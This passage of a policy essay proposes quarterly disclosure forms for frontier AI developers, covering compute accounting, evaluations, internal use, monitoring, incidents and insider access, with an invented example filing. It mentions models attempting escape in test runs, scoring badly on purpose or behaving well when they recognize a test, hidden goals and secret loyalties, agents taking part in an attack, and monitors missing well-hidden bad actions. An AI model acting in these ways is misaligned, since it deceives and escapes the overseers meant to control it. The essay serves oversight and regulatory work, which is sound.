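The usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token is for training on existing text. In reinforcement learning the model also has to write its own attempts. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) adds up three parts of this work: writing the attempts, having a reference copy of the model score them, and updating the model. The first two each take about two operations per parameter for every token, and the update takes about six:

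operations ≈ (2 + 2 + 6) × parameters × tokens in the attempts

The model in the earlier example has 500 billion parameters and took 1.2 × 10^26 operations to pre-train. If its attempts at tasks came to 4 trillion tokens, reinforcement learning would add

10 × (5 × 10^11) × (4 × 10^12) = 2 × 10^25 operations.

Some methods don't use a reference copy, which lowers the total to 1.6 × 10^25. Others use separate models to grade the attempts, which adds compute. The form would have to list the compute for each of these parts separately, or two developers could do the same work and report different amounts.

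Reinforcement learning also looks much smaller in operations than in chip-hours. Chips usually reach a lower share of their peak speed when a model is generating text than when it is learning from existing text. Epoch AI assumes 15% to 35% for pre-training and 5% to 20% for reinforcement learning. At 10% of peak, the 2 × 10^25 operations in the example would take about 56 million chip-hours. That is two-thirds of the chip-hours spent on pre-training for one-sixth of the operations.

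Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* adds that an operation used to train a model to reason probably improves it more than one used for pre-training. A developer could therefore move compute from pre-training to reinforcement learning and get a stronger model without changing the total it reports. Reporting the compute for each stage on a separate line would reveal the change.

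Distillation further complicates the count because a small "student" model learns from the outputs of a larger "teacher" and so benefits from compute the developer has already used. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) estimates that distillation and similar methods could produce a model about as capable as its teacher with roughly a tenth of the compute.

*When Does Reasoning Help Entity Disambiguation?* (2026), a study that trained small models this way, counts six operations per student parameter and two per teacher parameter for each training token. Suppose the 500-billion-parameter model teaches a 50-billion-parameter student on 20 trillion tokens. The compute reported for the student depends on whether the count includes the teacher's operations.

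| What the count includes | Operations | Thresholds passed |
|---|---|---|
| The student's training | 0.6 × 10^25 | None |
| Also the teacher's work during that training | 2.6 × 10^25 | EU (10^25) |
| Also the teacher's own training | 16.6 × 10^25 | EU and US (10^26) |

Existing guidance differs on which compute to count. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) exclude compute used to train the teacher model, run safety tests, or do exploratory research. They include compute used to generate private training data, even data the developer discards. If a model writes 100 examples and the developer keeps ten, the compute for all 100 counts.

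The *Issue Brief* from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, would not count versions of a model that the developer trained and discarded, because information from them does not go directly into the final model. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) would instead count everything a project spends.

A narrow compute count is better for estimating what one model can do, and a wide count is better for judging how much effort a rival would need to build it from scratch. In a quarterly filing, the developer could report each training stage separately and name the teacher model, so officials could calculate whichever total they needed. Naming the teacher also prevents double counting. If one teacher had five students and the company included the teacher's training in each student's total, adding those totals would greatly overstate the company's overall compute.

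Some developers don't know the full history of their own model. *Thomson* (2026), for example, describes applying further training and reinforcement learning to a model with publicly available weights. A company that did this could report its own compute exactly but would have to take the original developer's figure on trust, if there was one. The form should let it enter "unknown" for that part, because a guess would look more reliable than it was.

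### When an altered model counts as a new one

Developers constantly adjust their models, so a list of every version would be impractically long. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that a company that modifies a model becomes responsible for it as a new provider only if the change takes more than a third of the original training compute. That rule works for assigning responsibility, but it would be a poor way to choose which versions to list, because removing a model's safeguards can take very little compute and make the model much more dangerous.

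Delaney and colleagues propose a better test, which would include an internal system if it posed a higher risk than any model the developer had released, because it was more capable, had fewer safeguards, or was trained with a method that made hidden goals harder to rule out. The form could require a new entry for any version that met one of these conditions, even a variant of a listed model. An auditor could check the list by searching the logs of internal use for models missing from it.

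The list would often reach officials too late if a company released a model soon after it began using it internally. Anthropic started using Claude Mythos Preview internally on February 24, 2026, and announced it on April 7. A first-quarter filing would have included the model, but even with a 15-day deadline, it would not have been due until April 15. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for about six months before releasing it, so that model would have appeared in time, and a model that never leaves the company would appear every quarter.

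### Comparing results when the tests change

Evaluation results are among the hardest figures to compare over time. Once models solve nearly every task in a test, the test can no longer measure progress, and developers replace it with a harder one. They also have to replace tests whose questions have leaked into the training data. A lower score on the new test might mean the model is weaker, or only that the questions are harder.

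The best remedy is for the developer to keep an older model and run it on both versions whenever a test changes. If the older model scored 60% on the old version and 35% on the new one, and a newer model scored 50% on the new one, an official could tell that the newer model was stronger, even though 50% is less than 60%. This fails if the new version is so hard that the older model scores close to zero, so each new version should keep some of the old tasks, much as exam boards reuse questions to compare one year's students with the next.

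*Thomson* uses a related approach. It tracks how far each stage of training moves a model from its starting point, using only about 10% to 15% of the examples in each test, and evaluates the finished model on separate tests. A regulator could similarly keep some tasks hidden from developers until the official test. These tasks would still leak eventually, but they would stay useful longer than public ones.

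A model may do better on the same test with more time, more attempts or better tools, so the form should record those conditions. It should also include the number of runs. If a model tries to escape eight times in 1,000 runs and its predecessor did so four times in 1,000, the difference could easily be chance. The same rates over 10,000 runs would be much stronger evidence that the models differ.

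Models can also score badly on purpose, or behave well because they recognize a test, so a low score on a dangerous skill is weaker evidence than a high one. An outside evaluator could rerun a few randomly chosen tests. This would catch careless or selective reporting by the company, but not necessarily a model that was hiding its abilities.

Kolt and colleagues warn that a duty to disclose results could deter companies from testing rigorously. A short list of required tests would reduce this problem. A company that skipped one would have to enter "not run" and give a reason, so it could not avoid a bad result just by not testing.

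### Internal use and incidents

Many of the permissions in the internal-use schedule could be yes-or-no questions, such as whether models can start a large training run without a person's approval, put code into the company's main systems, or expand their own access. The company would also give the date each answer last changed, and an examiner could check the settings directly.

For research automation, companies would report amounts from which officials could calculate shares. The most useful amounts are the compute used for experiments that AI agents launched on their own and the compute used for all experiments. Delaney and colleagues also suggest comparing what a company spends on running models for research with what it pays its researchers. This comparison is easy to make, but a price cut or raises for researchers would change the result even if the models did the same work.

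Human review is hard to define because often one AI system writes code, another checks it, and a person approves a batch of 50 changes at once. The form could count a change as reviewed only if a person opened it and had the power to reject it. Developers could also report the hours spent on review. Most software companies keep a record of who approved each change and when, so an auditor could check the count on a sample of changes.

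If AI systems do most of the checking, officials also need to know how well those systems do it. Delaney and colleagues would have companies report how many known bad actions their monitors catch and how often they raise false alarms. A company could plant 200 such actions among its agents' normal work. If the monitors caught 150, the company could report a 75% detection rate, though a real attempt might be better hidden than a planted one.

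The incident schedule would include near misses, in which a model took or attempted a forbidden action but a safeguard or luck prevented harm. The company would start with the number of incidents still open from the last filing, add new ones and subtract those it had closed. Each incident that led to an event report would be listed with that report's number, so officials could match the two and ask why the other incidents had not qualified for one.

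Companies would still have to agree on what counts as one incident. About 700 of OpenAI's agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face, which could count as one incident or 700. It seems better to count episodes with a common cause as one incident and report the number of agents separately. Otherwise, one attack could add more to a company's count than a year of unrelated failures. To check for missed incidents, an auditor could run newer monitors over a sample of old logs, as OpenAI did after the attack.

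### Who controls the strongest models

In *Managing Risks from Internal AI Systems*, Acharya and Delaney argue that AI companies' security is probably too weak to protect internal models from theft, misuse and sabotage by skilled attackers, including foreign governments. The companies' own employees include some of the people best placed to help such attackers.

Leaders can also misuse a model. Forethought, a research organization, argued in 2025 that a small group could use advanced AI to seize power. Its proposals included checking models for secret loyalties, which are hidden training that makes a model serve one person or group. The filing could include the date of the last independent check and who did it, although there may be no reliable way to find a well-hidden loyalty.

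Delaney and colleagues propose reporting how many people can use, retrain or copy each internal model, and how many can use versions with fewer safeguards. They also suggest describing which sensitive operations need more than one person's approval. The schedule includes both the number of people with access and the smallest number who could authorize unrestricted use, because the two have to be read together. A company can reduce the risk of theft by letting fewer people reach its strongest model, but if only one person has access, nobody can stop that person from misusing it.

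The filing should cover who can change the access rules and how often the company made exceptions to them, because the rules alone might not show who has real power. A chief executive might need a second person's approval but be able to fire anyone who refused. An engineer with no right to use a model might be able to change the list of people who can. The filing should also count AI agents that hold passwords or other credentials, since an agent with access to the weights could copy them as easily as an employee could.

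An official or approved tester could check these entries by trying to reach the weights from an ordinary employee's account. They could also check the approval records, because a second signature would add little protection if the same two people had approved all of each other's requests within a minute. Delaney and colleagues would put details of insider protections in a confidential annex, because a full description could help someone get around them.

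### Two quarters at an invented developer

The table below shows part of an invented company's filing, alongside its figures for the previous quarter. Model 7 is the model from the earlier examples, and Model 6 is its predecessor.

| Line | April–June | July–September |
|---|---|---|
| Chip-hours available (millions) | 437 | 508 |
| Training | 40 | 139 |
| Research experiments | 180 | 120 |
| Internal use | 38 | 76 |
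| Customers | 164 | 158 |
| Idle | 15 | 15 |
| Model 7 | Planned; training to start July 1 | Trained; in internal use since September 1; unreleased |
| Escape attempts in 10,000 test runs | Model 6: 150 (test version 3) | Model 7: 80; Model 6: 40 (both on version 4) |
| Code changes written by models | 400,000 | 900,000 |
| Changes a person reviewed | 352,000 | 468,000 |
| Hours of human review | 30,000 | 31,000 |
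| Incidents open at start | 6 | 3 |
| New incidents | 14 | 22 |
| Incidents closed | 15 | 17 |
| Incidents open at end | 5 | 8 |
| Agent-hours (millions), with share monitored | 10 (60%) | 20 (90%) |
| Fewest people needed to authorize unrestricted use of the strongest model | 3 | 1 |

The rise in training compute was expected because the company had said it would train Model 7. The doubling of internal use is more interesting because the company was running its models more for its own purposes while customers used slightly less compute.

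On the company's revised escape test, Model 7 made 80 escape attempts, twice as many as Model 6, the model it replaced. Model 6 had made 150 attempts on the old version. Without Model 6's result on the revised test, an official would probably have concluded that attempts had fallen.

Human review had not kept up with the agents. The share of code changes that a person reviewed fell from 88% to 52%, and the number that nobody reviewed rose from 48,000 to 432,000. Reviewers also spent about four minutes on each change they opened, down from five. The unreviewed changes might all have been trivial, but an examiner could check a sample.

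The increase in incidents is less worrying than it seems, because monitoring tripled from 6 million agent-hours in the first of these quarters to 18 million in the second. New incidents per million monitored hours fell from about 2.3 to 1.2. An official should ask whether the company chose to monitor the safest work, because the comparison is fair only if it did not.

The company reported five open incidents at the end of June but three at the start of July. It may have decided that two were not incidents, or lost track of them. Software could flag the difference within seconds, and the company would have to explain it.

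The last line would justify calling the company the same day. In three months, the company cut the number of people needed to authorize unrestricted use of its strongest model from three to one. During the same period, it started using a model that was more likely to try to escape, and let far more code through without human review. Each change might have a reasonable explanation on its own. As with Silicon Valley Bank, the warning comes from combining figures on different schedules, so someone has to read the whole filing.

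The filing would give officials good reason to ask what Model 7 was doing, who could authorize its unrestricted use and why the company had changed the rule, though it could not establish that the model was dangerous. Officials could ask these questions in October, about six weeks after the model came into use.

### What critics would leave out

A form that covered the full lists from Kolt and colleagues and Delaney and colleagues would be very long. It could include staff surveys, descriptions of training data, software inventories, background checks and results from dozens of tests. The extra detail would leave companies fewer gaps to exploit and might reveal a danger nobody had thought to measure. But a small team of officials would struggle to read it every quarter, and companies' answers would not be comparable without many more definitions.

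Developers have reasons to prefer a short form. Kolt and colleagues list four: rivals could learn commercial secrets, bad news could damage a company's reputation, disclosures could be used in lawsuits, and a company that reports could be at a disadvantage to competitors that don't. A mandatory form solves the last problem. The first three concerns apply to some lines of the form more than others.

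The compute split is probably the most commercially sensitive item. The broad division between research and customers seems worth keeping in the filing, especially since Anthropic has published a version of it in dollars. A finer breakdown by type of experiment would reveal more to competitors, so officials could instead inspect it at the company's offices when they had a reason to.

The Frontier Model Forum would require developers to report only the best variant of each underlying model in a six-month period, because assessing every variant would be expensive and add little. This is a good reason not to run every test on every version, but it hardly justifies leaving versions off the list, since one with its safeguards removed might not be the "best" by any ordinary measure. The group's proposal to accept approximations that change total compute by less than 5% is easier to support, since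 the EU already allows an error of 30%.

Company lawyers would likely try to limit the reporting of near misses, because a long list could look terrible in court even if it mainly showed that the company was watching carefully. Kolt and colleagues suggest protecting companies from legal liability that arises from reporting. The protection should be narrow, so that an honest count could not be used against a company but the company would still be responsible for any harm its models caused.

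Security specialists might object to parts of the insider schedule, and to Kolt and colleagues' suggestion that companies list known weaknesses in the software they use. Anyone who stole that list would know where to attack. The filing could instead give the number of serious weaknesses still unfixed after 30 days, and the company could keep the details.

Staff estimates of how much AI speeds up their work would be the easiest items to drop from a quarterly form, because they depend heavily on how the question is worded and who answers it. Long explanations of a model's safety could come once a year, or whenever a company started using a much stronger model. Delaney and colleagues would let routine quarterly reports largely repeat the previous explanation and reuse results from expensive tests that were still valid. They would also require companies to explain what they left out, which would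 help officials tell deliberate omissions from oversights.

A short form of about 20 to 30 figures therefore seems the better place to start, provided its definitions are firm and it covers all seven subjects. Its main weakness is that companies would learn exactly what officials were watching. An open question asking what a company's models did that quarter that it did not expect could partly make up for this, even if the answers were hard to compare.
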